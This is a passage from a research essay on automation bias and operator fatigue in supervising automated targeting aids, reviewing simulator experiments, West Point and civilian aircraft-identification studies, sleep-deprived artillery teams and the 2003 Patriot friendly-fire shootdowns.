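In the first experiment, 42 students worked with a diagnostic aid that gave its first wrong diagnosis near the end. Eighteen of them accepted it, while only one of the 14 students working without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Seven of the 18 had skipped some essential readings. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid's diagnosis.

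The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit. Those who accepted it spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, as if they had noticed nothing unusual.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped each student as soon as the student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, then asked what the readings had been. Eleven of the 88 students had accepted it. Six of the 11 had not checked everything. Four had opened all the essential readings but could not report them correctly, and three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, when the actual flow was much lower. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

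A memory test cannot fully distinguish between not seeing something and forgetting it a moment later. But of the 77 students who caught the error, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked, so poor memory alone is an unlikely explanation.

Suppose the software at a fence labels a shepherd carrying a stick "armed person", and three operators approve the shot. The first never zooms in. The second zooms in but mistakes the stick for a rifle. The third recognizes the stick but assumes the sensors must have picked up something else. Requiring operators to open the camera view before they approve would help with the first operator but not necessarily with the other two. The console's log would also show that the second operator had followed the correct procedure.

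### When the machine waits for a yes

One of the aids in the first spacecraft experiment worked much like approval mode. Once the student confirmed the diagnosis and the plan, the aid carried out the plan. With the other two aids, the student had to do some or all of that work by hand. All three gave the same diagnoses, but students who only had to confirm took about 21 seconds to settle on the correct repair, compared with 28 for the others, and skipped more of the laborious checks.

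Yet they were no more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Five of 14 did, compared with six and seven of 14 in the other two groups. A real difference might not show up in groups this small, but the experiment gives no reason to think that approval by button made anyone more likely to accept a wrong answer.

An earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, with nearly the same task, included an aid that acted by itself unless the person vetoed it. People with that aid spent more time cross-checking than people whose aid only made recommendations. One possible reason is that the veto period had a fixed length, so agreeing quickly saved no time. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret.

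Approval mode is still the safer of the two modes at a fence, but it gives operators a reason to agree quickly, because the task ends when they agree.

### Why a better machine may get a weaker check

In a 2016 review of research, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that people see a consistently accurate aid fail less often, so they have less reason to check it.

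Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, take this finding to mean that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. That goes slightly further than the finding, which compares steady accuracy with varying accuracy. But a very accurate classifier has little room to vary, so better target recognition will usually make the aid steadier too.

A more accurate classifier may make the system safer even if the operator checks it less carefully. Suppose an old classifier mislabels one figure in 20 and the operator catches 80 percent of its mistakes, so one figure in 100 keeps a wrong label. A new classifier mislabels only one in 500, but the operator has come to trust it and catches just 30 percent of its mistakes. About one figure in 700 then keeps a wrong label.

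Assuming that the operator would still catch 80 percent of the mistakes would give a predicted rate of uncaught mistakes of one in 2,500. The real rate would be three and a half times higher. An army that buys a better classifier therefore cannot assume that its operators will catch the same share of mistakes as they did with the old one.

The average error rate also doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes are concentrated in particular situations. One mistake in 700 may be tolerable if the mistakes are spread evenly. But if most of them involve shepherds with sticks at dusk, those shepherds face a much higher risk, and the long run of correct labels the operator has seen comes mainly from other people and other times of day.

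### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Most early experiments on automation bias involved civilian tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults on a military task, with 1,000 participants in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and South Korea. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

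Participants first identified five practice aircraft, with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten test aircraft, five easier and five harder, whose features were partly or completely hidden. After answering, they usually received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In a control condition, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

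The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task (high confidence) or as "still undergoing testing" (low confidence). They randomly varied whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the times they could. When the advice came from an AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20 percent of the time, those with a little more switched 25 percent of the time, and those with the most switched 16 percent of the time. They interpret this as aversion among novices, overconfidence among people who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot. People were also more likely to switch if they trusted AI more or if the advice was labelled high-confidence, and less likely if they had done well in practice.

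The curve is real but shallow, and even the statistical models that include both background and attitudes to AI poorly predict who will switch. Their pseudo-R², a measure of fit on which 0 means no predictive value, is about 0.01 or less. Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because someone who changes a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as someone who does the reverse. Among people who had done poorly in practice, about half of the switches prompted by the AI corrected a mistake among those who knew least about AI, rising to nearly 70 percent among those who knew most. That fits the idea that knowledge improves judgement, at least for people who were struggling with the task.

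### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper reports several rates that are easy to confuse because they have different denominators.

| What the rate counts | Cadets | Civilians | As a share of |
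|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% | all rounds with advice, from a human or an AI |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| The same, estimated after adjusting for other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% | easier rounds in which the AI advice was wrong |
| Did not switch after right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% | all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

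The paper's text also gives overall switching rates of 6.5 percent for cadets and 11.6 percent for civilians, about half those in the first row, and does not explain the difference. The first-row figures are safer to quote because they match the paper's only definition of switching, which is giving a different answer after the advice. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched at a little over half the civilian rate.

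The third row is the most useful for a sentry post. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in twelve and civilians nearly one time in five. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are better calibrated, meaning that their trust matches the aid's reliability more closely, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. In practice they got 77 percent right and the civilians 52 percent. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 percent, so the typical civilian in this comparison was close to guessing, even with unlimited time and a guide to the features. A person who is guessing has little reason to defend their first answer, so it is sensible for them to follow advice.

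There are two replies to this objection. First, the cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill and effort. Second, wrong advice can only mislead someone who started with the right answer. Cadets were probably right more often at first, so they had more chances to be misled, yet they were misled less often. The difference in behaviour is therefore probably real, but the study cannot show how much of it comes from learning about AI and how much from knowing what the aircraft's tail looks like.

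The civilians were surveyed in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had made AI mistakes familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because the task did not change and the average person still knows little about AI. But they also attribute some of the cadets' greater AI background to those three years. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. The two groups also differed in nationality, since the civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from one American academy. American students surveyed in the same month as the cadets would have been a fairer comparison.

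The cadets switched nearly twice as often when given the high-confidence description of the adviser, and the researchers count this in the cadets' favour. But the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Trusting a tester's description is reasonable when the tester is honest, and the cadets couldn't discover otherwise because they got no feedback during the test. The experiment shows that a reassuring label changes what future officers do. It did not test whether they would notice that the label was undeserved, which matters for an army whose information about a gun's accuracy comes from the manufacturer.

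The survey took about 12 minutes. Nobody was tired, no one would die if a cadet was wrong, and the reward was a bonus of 0.1 percent of the course marks. Real stakes might make an operator more careful or more willing to defer to a machine, and we cannot tell which from this survey.

The participants also probably did better than they would have at a sentry post, because they had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice and so could not skip looking at the aircraft. A sentry operator usually sees the machine's label first. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often operators approve a label without checking it, or how often they overlook an intruder because no alert sounded. Its well-prepared young participants gave up a right answer one time in twelve after forming their own view, but this figure doesn't estimate how often a sentry operator would approve a wrong label.

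### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion can be just as dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew, they say, rejected the combat system's correct identification of an airliner. A sentry operator who dismisses a correct "armed person" label lets an attacker through, while one who dismisses a correct "unarmed" label is imagining a threat and may get a farmer killed.

In some jobs people do better by leaving the machine alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. Kahn uses the example to argue that putting a person in control does not by itself make a system safe. The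 example does not justify keeping a sentry operator's hands off the controls, because a catapult launch is a well-understood physical problem that the Navy has repeated many times, while deciding whether a stranger in a field means harm is poorly understood and hard to test.

The West Point study is weak evidence that aversion is common and that military education does nothing to reduce it. Both groups "rejected" right advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But the AI was right in only about half of those rounds, so people would have had to reject right advice about nine times in ten, which is hard to believe.

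The likely explanation is that the count includes people who already had the right answer. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the person switched to match it, so someone who was right from the start and heard the AI agree would be counted as rejecting the advice. According to the paper, the analysis covered only advice that contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, would give about 519 rounds with advice. The paper's total is 516, too close to 519 for the rounds where the cadet and the AI agreed to have been excluded. If so, the study cannot show how common aversion was, or whether the two groups differed.

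Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015, provide better evidence. In their experiments, people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. The spacecraft students also lost trust in their aid after it failed, and regained it only after about 20 correct diagnoses. But they responded by checking the aid thoroughly, and only 2 of the 44 who had seen an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end.

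The difference may be that the students could check the machine's answer, while the people with the forecasting model could only choose whether to use it. A sentry operator may be in either position. An operator who distrusts the label can look more closely and challenge the figure if the picture is clear and there are ten minutes to spare. But if the screen shows only a grey blur at 2,000 metres, the operator has little to check the label against until the figure comes closer.

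## Does a tired operator check the machine less?

Researchers studying automation bias have mostly ignored how tired the operator is, although a sentry operator at four in the morning may have been awake since the previous day. Tiredness could plausibly make operators check the machine less, because believing the label on the screen takes the least effort. It could also make them check more, because they know they are not at their best and worry about making a mistake.

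In 1997 the psychologist Robert Hockey published his compensatory control model, in which people who are tired or under stress try harder to protect the goals they care about most and, as a result, neglect the goals they care about less. Two experiments by Hockey, Jürgen Sauer and others fit this model. After a night of lost sleep, people supervising a simulated industrial process could still find and repair faults, but they gathered information in less demanding ways and did worse at their side tasks.

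Under the model, tired operators should check the machine more if they see checking as central to their job, but checking should be among the first tasks they drop if they see it as a formality. So the model is only useful to an army that knows how its operators rank their tasks, and that ranking may differ from the one in the manual.

### The artillery teams

*The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations*, by Belenky, Penetar and colleagues, describes US Army simulations in 1977 in which five-man teams from the 82nd Airborne Division worked for 36 hours in a mock fire direction centre. The team in such a centre receives a target's location by radio and works out how to aim guns whose crews cannot see it. The team also keeps a situation map to check that the target is not a hospital, school or church.

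In this account, the teams calculated accurately for all 36 hours but stopped updating the map after about 24. When the experimenters called for fire on a hospital early in the simulation, the teams looked at the map and questioned the request. Later, with the map out of date, they fired without hesitating.

This shortcut is unsafe because the operator drops a safety check while the visible output stays good. Anyone who judged those teams by their firing data would have thought them fit to carry on. An operator guarding a fence might still acknowledge every alert within seconds, answer the radio and keep a tidy log, but no longer know where the friendly patrols are.

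Neither *Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat*, the original report by Banderet, Stokes and colleagues, nor its companion report mentions the hospital. The report describes four teams. Teams 2 and 3 each did two 38-hour runs with a rest between them. Teams 1 and 4 each started a single run that they were told might last 86 hours, and gave up after 48 and 45 hours respectively. The officer of Team 4, the least experienced team, was still concerned about targets in restricted areas until he agreed that his men had had enough. The hospital story may still be true, since Belenky worked at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, a partner in the simulations, and the two reports contain only selected data. But it is a recollection without numbers, so it deserves less weight than the published measurements.

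Those measurements support a milder version of the story. All four teams generally stayed accurate to the end when a call for immediate fire came in, though three of them became more than 35 percent slower. The work they left undone was mostly preparation. Over the first 36 hours, the sergeants, who were supposed to update the weather corrections for targets planned in advance, left 12 percent of this work undone in Team 2, 36 percent in Team 3, 86 percent in Team 4 and 100 percent in Team 1. In Team 4, the share of reports on other units' positions that the radio operator left undecoded rose from about 30 percent to about 80 percent. This is the closest match in the published data to the neglected map.

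The updating and the position reports were each done by one man alone, and nobody asked for the results or complained when they were missing. A call for fire involved the whole team, and the role players on the radio objected at once if the answer was late or wrong.

Lost sleep cannot explain all of this neglect. Team 1 did none of the updating in its first 36 hours, even while everyone was fresh, and Team 4 stopped after doing very little. Some operators never take up an unrewarded check. The effect of tiredness is easier to see in the two better teams, which did most of the updating at first and less of it later in their runs.

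The companion report, Banderet, Stokes and colleagues, in *Simulated, Sustained-Combat Operations in the Field Artillery Fire Direction Center (FDC)*, adds something that neither guess about tiredness predicts by itself. Every six hours the script included two quiet spells of 10 to 12 minutes. Teams 1 and 4 increasingly used them to catch up, and their talk became more businesslike, for about the first 30 hours in Team 1 and the first 18 in Team 4. Then the businesslike talk fell away, even though the pile of unfinished work was still growing. The men had got up two hours before the start, so they compensated until they had been awake for somewhere between 20 and 32 hours, and then began to let things go. (They may also have been pacing themselves, since they believed that more than two days remained.)

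Belenky also debriefed US crews after a friendly-fire incident in the 1991 Gulf War. They had slept only in snatches for more than 48 hours when their six Bradley armoured vehicles formed a line at dusk. At about one in the morning, their thermal sights showed hot spots moving towards them. For reasons that remained unclear, the crews watched without acting until the hot spots, which were Iraqi personnel carriers, ran into the line. In the fight that followed, Bradleys on the right of the line destroyed two Bradleys on the left, believing they were firing forward at Iraqis. Both crews escaped unhurt.

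Belenky concluded that the crews could still aim but had lost track of where they and everyone else were. That is reasonable, although darkness, burning vehicles and surprise might have confused rested crews too. The hours before the shooting are at least as relevant to a sentry post, because its operator has to notice and act on a warm shape moving on a thermal picture.

### A night on the spacecraft simulator

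Manzey's group in Berlin, which ran the spacecraft experiments, also tested people on the simulator after a night without sleep. The tired participants checked the machine more, the opposite of what the artillery story would suggest.

Thirty-two engineering students trained for four hours and then passed a test. Each later worked two sessions a week apart, one from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the other from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m. They began the night session after 20 hours awake, having got up at 8 a.m. the previous day. Half used an aid that only diagnosed faults, and half used the one that also carried out the repair once they had confirmed it.

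In each session the students worked by hand for 40 minutes, with the aid for two hours, and by hand again for 40 minutes. The aid gave only one wrong diagnosis, at the end of the aided work in the second session. Sixteen students did that session during the day, and the other 16 did it at night.

By day, 7 of 16 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. At night, only 1 of 16 did.

The students also checked more at night when the aid was right. They opened 97 percent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 percent by day, and took 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 19.6. This is consistent with the daytime errors, since the seven students who accepted the faulty diagnosis had opened an average of 61.5 percent of the necessary readings, while the nine who caught it had opened all of them. More thorough checking directly addresses that kind of mistake.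 It would help less when someone opens every reading and still misreads it, as many students did in the group's other experiments.

How far can 32 people carry this result? Eight of them made the error. If time of day made no difference, those eight would be scattered at random over the two groups of 16. Fisher's exact test counts the ways this could happen:

*P(at most 1 of the 8 in the night group) = [C(16,0) × C(16,8) + C(16,1) × C(16,7)] ÷ C(32,8) ≈ 0.019*

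Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. A split this lopsided in either direction has twice that probability, about 0.037. So chance is an unlikely explanation, but the result is fragile. The probability would be 0.11 if one more student had made the error at night, or 0.08 if one fewer had made it by day. The true error rates are also very uncertain, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about 20 to 70 percent by day and near zero to 30 percent at night.

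The groups also differed in the order of their sessions. The students who met the wrong diagnosis by day had done their first session at night, and the others had done theirs by day. Perhaps students who had struggled through a night with a faultless aid relaxed when they came back rested. The difference in checking is better supported, because it comes from comparing the same 32 people by day and by night.

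The extra care had drawbacks. Students had to click an icon to confirm the radio link whenever it appeared, and at night they became slower at this as the session went on, though they were no worse at their other side task, recording carbon dioxide levels every minute. They also reported more effort. When the aid was switched off for the last 40 minutes, students who had used the more automated aid took longer to identify faults at night than by day, but students whose aid had only made diagnoses did not.

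For a sentry post, that last finding may matter as much as the first. The most automated aid kept tired people performing as well as rested ones while it was running. An army might reasonably choose such an aid for the night shift and discover its drawback only when the tracker freezes.

### Is it the hour or the lost sleep?

The Berlin students were both short of sleep and working at a bad hour. Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tried to separate these two factors in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*. They tested 49 students on the same simulator at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without deliberately keeping anyone up.

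The early-morning students looked at the oxygen and nitrogen readings more often than the afternoon students. When the aid first gave wrong advice, they took more steps to check it than they had with correct advice, while the afternoon students took no extra steps. The difference between the two groups' reactions fell just short of statistical significance. So the extra care does not seem to require a whole night without sleep.

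But it didn't help the students. Only about 17 percent of the repairs they tried for that fault were right, and the early-morning group did no better than the afternoon group. Limited training may be the reason. These students had learned the simulator in under an hour, while the Berlin students had spent half a day on it and passed a test. Someone who doesn't know what a contradiction looks like can open every reading and still miss it. Similarly, a sentry operator can zoom in conscientiously and still not recognise a shovel if they have never seen one in infrared at 800 metres.

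The students also did a second exercise in which they had to steer, manage fuel, answer radio calls and watch for warning lights all at once. They noticed 64 percent of the red warning lights at 5 a.m., compared with 85 percent at 5 p.m. The loss appeared only when the steering was difficult, and watching for lights was the task people generally give the lowest priority. An operator who studies each alert closely at 5 a.m. may still be less likely to spot a person the software has not flagged.

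### Two hours with four drones

Psychologists at the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory studied passive fatigue by putting 131 students in charge of four simulated drones for two hours. The task was deliberately undemanding. Much of the flying was automatic, and something needed attention about twice a minute.

One task resembled approval mode. Each photograph showed two to seven tanks, some friendly and some hostile, and the two kinds differed only slightly in their proportions and the length of the gun barrel. The software put red boxes around the tanks it classified as hostile and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student had 20 seconds to open the picture and confirm the recommendation or choose the opposite. The software was right 86.7 percent of the time for 67 students and 60 percent of the time for the other 64. Another, easier task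 was to count green diamonds on a map.

On the strike task, students agreed with the software less as they tired, especially when it was the 60 percent version. The researchers had expected them to rely on it more.

Their decisions also got worse, so this does not look like healthy scepticism. With the 60 percent software, accuracy on the strike task was below its starting level from 45 to 105 minutes into the session. At its lowest it was about two standard deviations down, which is a very large drop. With the better software, the clearest dip came between 60 and 90 minutes and was about half as deep. The students also left more pictures unopened after the first 45 minutes.

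A fall in agreement is ambiguous because the operator may be rejecting more of the software's wrong advice, as a good check should, or more of its right advice, which is a mistake. The figures below are invented and assume software that is right 60 percent of the time.

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Agrees with the software | Decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95% | 40% | 73% | 81% |
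| Later, checking better | 95% | 15% | 63% | 91% |
| Later, rejecting more right advice | 70% | 40% | 58% | 66% |

Agreement has fallen in both later rows, but only one of these operators has improved. A commander who looked only at agreement could not tell which one.

Some algebra shows which of the two happened in the experiment. Let *r* be the share of advice that is right, *p* the chance that the operator accepts right advice, and *q* the chance that the operator accepts wrong advice. Then:

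*agreement = rp + (1 − r)q*

*accuracy = rp + (1 − r)(1 − q)*

*agreement + accuracy = 2rp + (1 − r)*

Accepting wrong advice raises agreement and lowers accuracy by the same amount, so its effect cancels when the two are added. If both fall while the software stays equally reliable, *p* must have fallen, meaning the students rejected more of the right advice. The software's reliability did vary a little from one quarter of an hour to the next, though not by design. The two totals cannot show whether the students also caught more of the wrong advice unless we know exactly how far each total fell.

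The researchers suggest that the students had come to see judging the software as an extra task, and ignored the software to save effort. The guess that tired people save effort by believing the software may therefore be right that they want to do less work but wrong about how they do it. They can also do less work by glancing at the picture and trusting their first impression.

Accuracy recovered in the last 15 minutes, when the students could see from the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. They could evidently still tell the tanks apart when they tried, so some of the earlier drop probably came from falling motivation. A sentry operator's accuracy might also recover just before the relief arrives, so a test at the end of a watch would be a poor measure of performance in the middle.

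### Trust, and handing over the wheel

The US Army has studied a similar question with its own drone operators. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, by Wilson, Long and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 22 qualified operators each flew a one-hour simulated mission in the evening, most of them after a duty day of more than 12 hours. A target-identification aid alerted them to armoured vehicles, and they had to verify each alert. The aid was 90 percent accurate for half of them and 70 percent accurate for the rest.

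The groups did not differ on the two main trust questionnaires, so the experiment failed in its main purpose of producing high and low trust on demand. But when the researchers sorted the operators by how tired they said they were, those with the better aid trusted it more than those with the worse one, and the gap grew with tiredness. It was 0.41 points among the least tired, 1.38 among the moderately tired and 5.02 among the most tired. Wilson and colleagues take this to mean that tired operators pay more attention to how accurate an aid is, and they cite the Berlin and four-drone experiments in support.

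Twenty-two people is a small sample for this finding, since two aids and three levels of tiredness split them into six groups averaging fewer than four operators each. The researchers also did not assign the levels of tiredness, and the operators rated theirs only after the mission. The distrust may therefore have caused the tiredness, because an hour of chasing false alerts from an aid they distrust could well wear people out. The finding is also about stated trust. An operator can say on a questionnaire that the aid is unreliable and still accept its next alert because checking is a nuisance.

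Neubauer and colleagues found in 2012 that tired drivers in a simulator were more likely to switch on automated driving when they had the choice, which gives some support to the guess that tired operators check less to save effort. But handing over a tedious job is different from accepting a particular answer without looking. A tired person might gladly let the machine steer and still be nervous about its judgement. For a sentry post, the driving result matters mainly for deciding who may change the gun's mode. An exhausted operator who can use a menu to switch from approval mode to veto mode has a reason to do so, because veto mode takes less effort.

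### Holding fire

Lost sleep affects some parts of shooting far more than others. According to Belenky and colleagues, soldiers who have gone 90 hours without sleep can still group their shots on a fixed target as tightly as when rested. When targets pop up at random times and places, their performance falls to less than 10 percent of normal. An armed sentry system takes over the aiming but leaves the operator to notice, recognise and decide, which are the skills that lost sleep impairs.

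Those pop-up targets test whether soldiers shoot when they should, but for people in front of a sentry gun, it matters more whether a tired operator can refrain from shooting. Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, studied that problem in rested people. Seven students with infrared guns cleared the rooms of a building, shooting enemies, who wore hats, and sparing friends, who did not. The students shot 3.6 percent of friends when 11 percent of the people they met were enemies, 4.8 percent when half were, and 23.5 percent when 89 percent were. The last figure is rough because it comes from only about four friends per student. Wilson and colleagues suggest that repeated firing becomes an automatic movement, which people cannot always stop in time when a friend appears.

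At a quiet fence, the operator would instead get into the habit of dismissing alerts, which endangers the post more than the farmers. The risk to farmers would grow during an attack, when the operator has just approved several real targets in a row and the next figure is someone fleeing the fighting. The experiment did not involve sleep loss, so it does not show whether tiredness makes such a habit harder to break.

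Two studies cited by the Berlin researchers, by Killgore in 2007 and Chaumet and colleagues in 2009, found that people take fewer risks after going without sleep for up to 36 hours. Whether this makes tired operators less likely to fire depends on which choice feels riskier to them. If the commander has warned of infiltrators that night, letting a figure reach the fence may feel riskier than firing.

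### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they gave people different kinds of tiredness and different things to check.

| | Kind of tiredness | Time available | Would anyone notice a skipped check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery teams | up to two days awake, constant work | seconds for urgent calls, longer for preparation | hardly ever | urgent work stayed accurate, preparation slipped |
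| Berlin students | 20 to 24 hours awake | a running clock, but no fixed limit on the check | yes, a wrong repair left the alarm on | more checking, fewer errors |
| Students at 5 a.m. | early hour, no planned sleep loss | much the same | yes, for the same reason | more checking, no better diagnosis |
| Students with four drones | two monotonous hours | 20 seconds a picture | less obviously, with no alarm to show a wrong decision | less agreement, worse decisions |

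I think the most important difference is how visible the skipped step was. If a Berlin student ordered the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red and the student had to keep controlling the system by hand. The experimenters had also told the students that checking was part of the main task. An artillery sergeant who skipped the weather corrections introduced a small error that nobody mentioned. Hockey's model would predict both results if people rank tasks by what happens when they neglect them.

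The effort a check takes also matters. In Berlin, a check took a few clicks and about 20 seconds. Keeping a situation map up to date takes hours of steady work, most of which turns out to have been unnecessary. Time pressure makes checking harder. When the experimenters called for fire on several targets at once, the artillery teams that had neglected their preparation had to do everything on the spot and skipped corrections to save time.

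The length and kind of tiredness may also matter. The Berlin students had been awake for 24 hours at most and dealt with a fault about every seven minutes, which may have helped keep them awake. The researchers think their result may apply mainly when the workload is low enough to leave effort to spare. Artillery Teams 1 and 4 also compensated at first, but could no longer do so at about the point where the Berlin experiment stopped. The drone students had not lost a night's sleep, and they may never have felt impaired enough to take extra care, because people don't take boredom as a warning the way they do sleepiness.

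No experiment has properly tested any of these explanations. Such a test would keep the same aid and the same people, and change only how much effort the check takes or how visible it is. The settings studied so far differ in so many ways that several explanations fit equally well.

### The conditions at a sentry post

When an alert sounds and the operator must decide whether to let the gun fire at a walking figure, the operator's situation is fairly similar to that of the Berlin students. The alarm has drawn attention to the problem, zooming in takes little effort, there are minutes to spare, and everyone agrees that the decision is the operator's main job. If operators are properly trained and have been awake for one night, there is no good reason to expect them to check the picture less carefully than by day, and they may even check it more carefully.

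Veto mode takes away much of this benefit, because tired people in these experiments kept their accuracy up by slowing down. The Berlin students needed about 23 seconds for a check at night, and the artillery teams took more than a third longer over urgent calls. Those figures come from other tasks, but an operator who has ten seconds to press stop can't slow down like that, because the gun will fire before they finish comparing the two cameras.

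The rest of the watch is much more like the artillery simulation. Somebody has to know where the patrols are, which farmer has permission to work near the fence, and which camera has been mislabelling animals since the fog came in, and should also check the raw video for people the software has missed. At many posts one person will do all this alone. The work takes constant effort and rarely changes a decision, and no alarm shows that it has stopped. A tired operator who stops doing it will look competent to a supervisor who sees only response times and the log.

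Such neglect can also spoil the check that the operator still makes. Suppose that at 4:40 a.m. the label reads "armed person", and the operator zooms in, looks hard for half a minute and correctly sees a man with a rifle. The picture cannot show that he belongs to a patrol that changed its route at 3 a.m. The operator wrote the message about the new route in the radio log but did not move the marker on the map.

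A second person might catch this if they keep a separate picture of the situation, but a commander who hears only "armed person, confirmed" has nothing to compare the report with. The commander may also be more tired than the operator. In US Army desert exercises described by Belenky and colleagues, soldiers in squads and vehicle crews slept seven to eight hours a night, while those at battalion and brigade headquarters slept little more than four. A sentry post is a much smaller unit and may not have the same gap, but it would be rash to assume that the commander giving final approval has slept better than the operator requesting it.

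## What went wrong when crews supervised automated air defences?

Students who accepted a wrong answer in the simulators faced, at worst, some extra work or a lower score. Air defence crews have made similar mistakes with live missiles. Military inquiries into those mistakes describe what the screens showed, how much time the crews had and what else had already broken, but contain very little about sleep.

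### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

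Several safeguards should have protected the Tornado, and all of them failed.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile | They covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq had, and a descending Tornado met them |
| The Tornado's encrypted IFF reply | It had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning |
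| An unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| The battery's link to its headquarters | The equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery |
| The route back to base | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
| The procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF | The Tornado's crew could not use it, because they did not know theirs had failed |

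The software had classified the Tornado as a missile partly because it received no IFF reply, so when the crew sent their own query and also got no reply, they gained almost no independent evidence. A sentry operator would make the same mistake by confirming the label "armed person" from the same blurry thermal image that the classifier had used.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit the battery. The crew made a commission error by following a wrong classification, but they were paying attention and following the rules.

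US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, held its own investigation. It blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's failed transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story. The British board agreed that the transponder was faulty but listed the fault as one of eight contributory factors.

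Fatigue is not among the eight factors, although the Patriot crew may have been tired given the hour. The Ministry's summary does not include how long the crew had been on duty or when they had last slept. The board also considered and dismissed other factors, which the summary does not list.

### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot commanders wanted a second check before any missile was launched. John Hawley reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that batteries put their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot and other air defence systems for more than 35 years.

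On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference made the Patriot system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the reported missile with its own seeker, found White's jet instead and killed him.

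Central Command instead concluded that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that the published summary does not explain why.

Hawley's version has the advantage of giving a cause. It also fits a CBS report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, in which a television reporter who was with a Patriot battery during the war describes operators facing "spurious targets" that the system had identified as ballistic missiles. But Hawley was writing a personal account 14 years later. A better way of recognising friendly aircraft might have saved White if Central Command was right. If Hawley was right, however, nobody in the battery was judging White's aircraft at all, and it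 would have been more useful to ask whether there was anything on that track.

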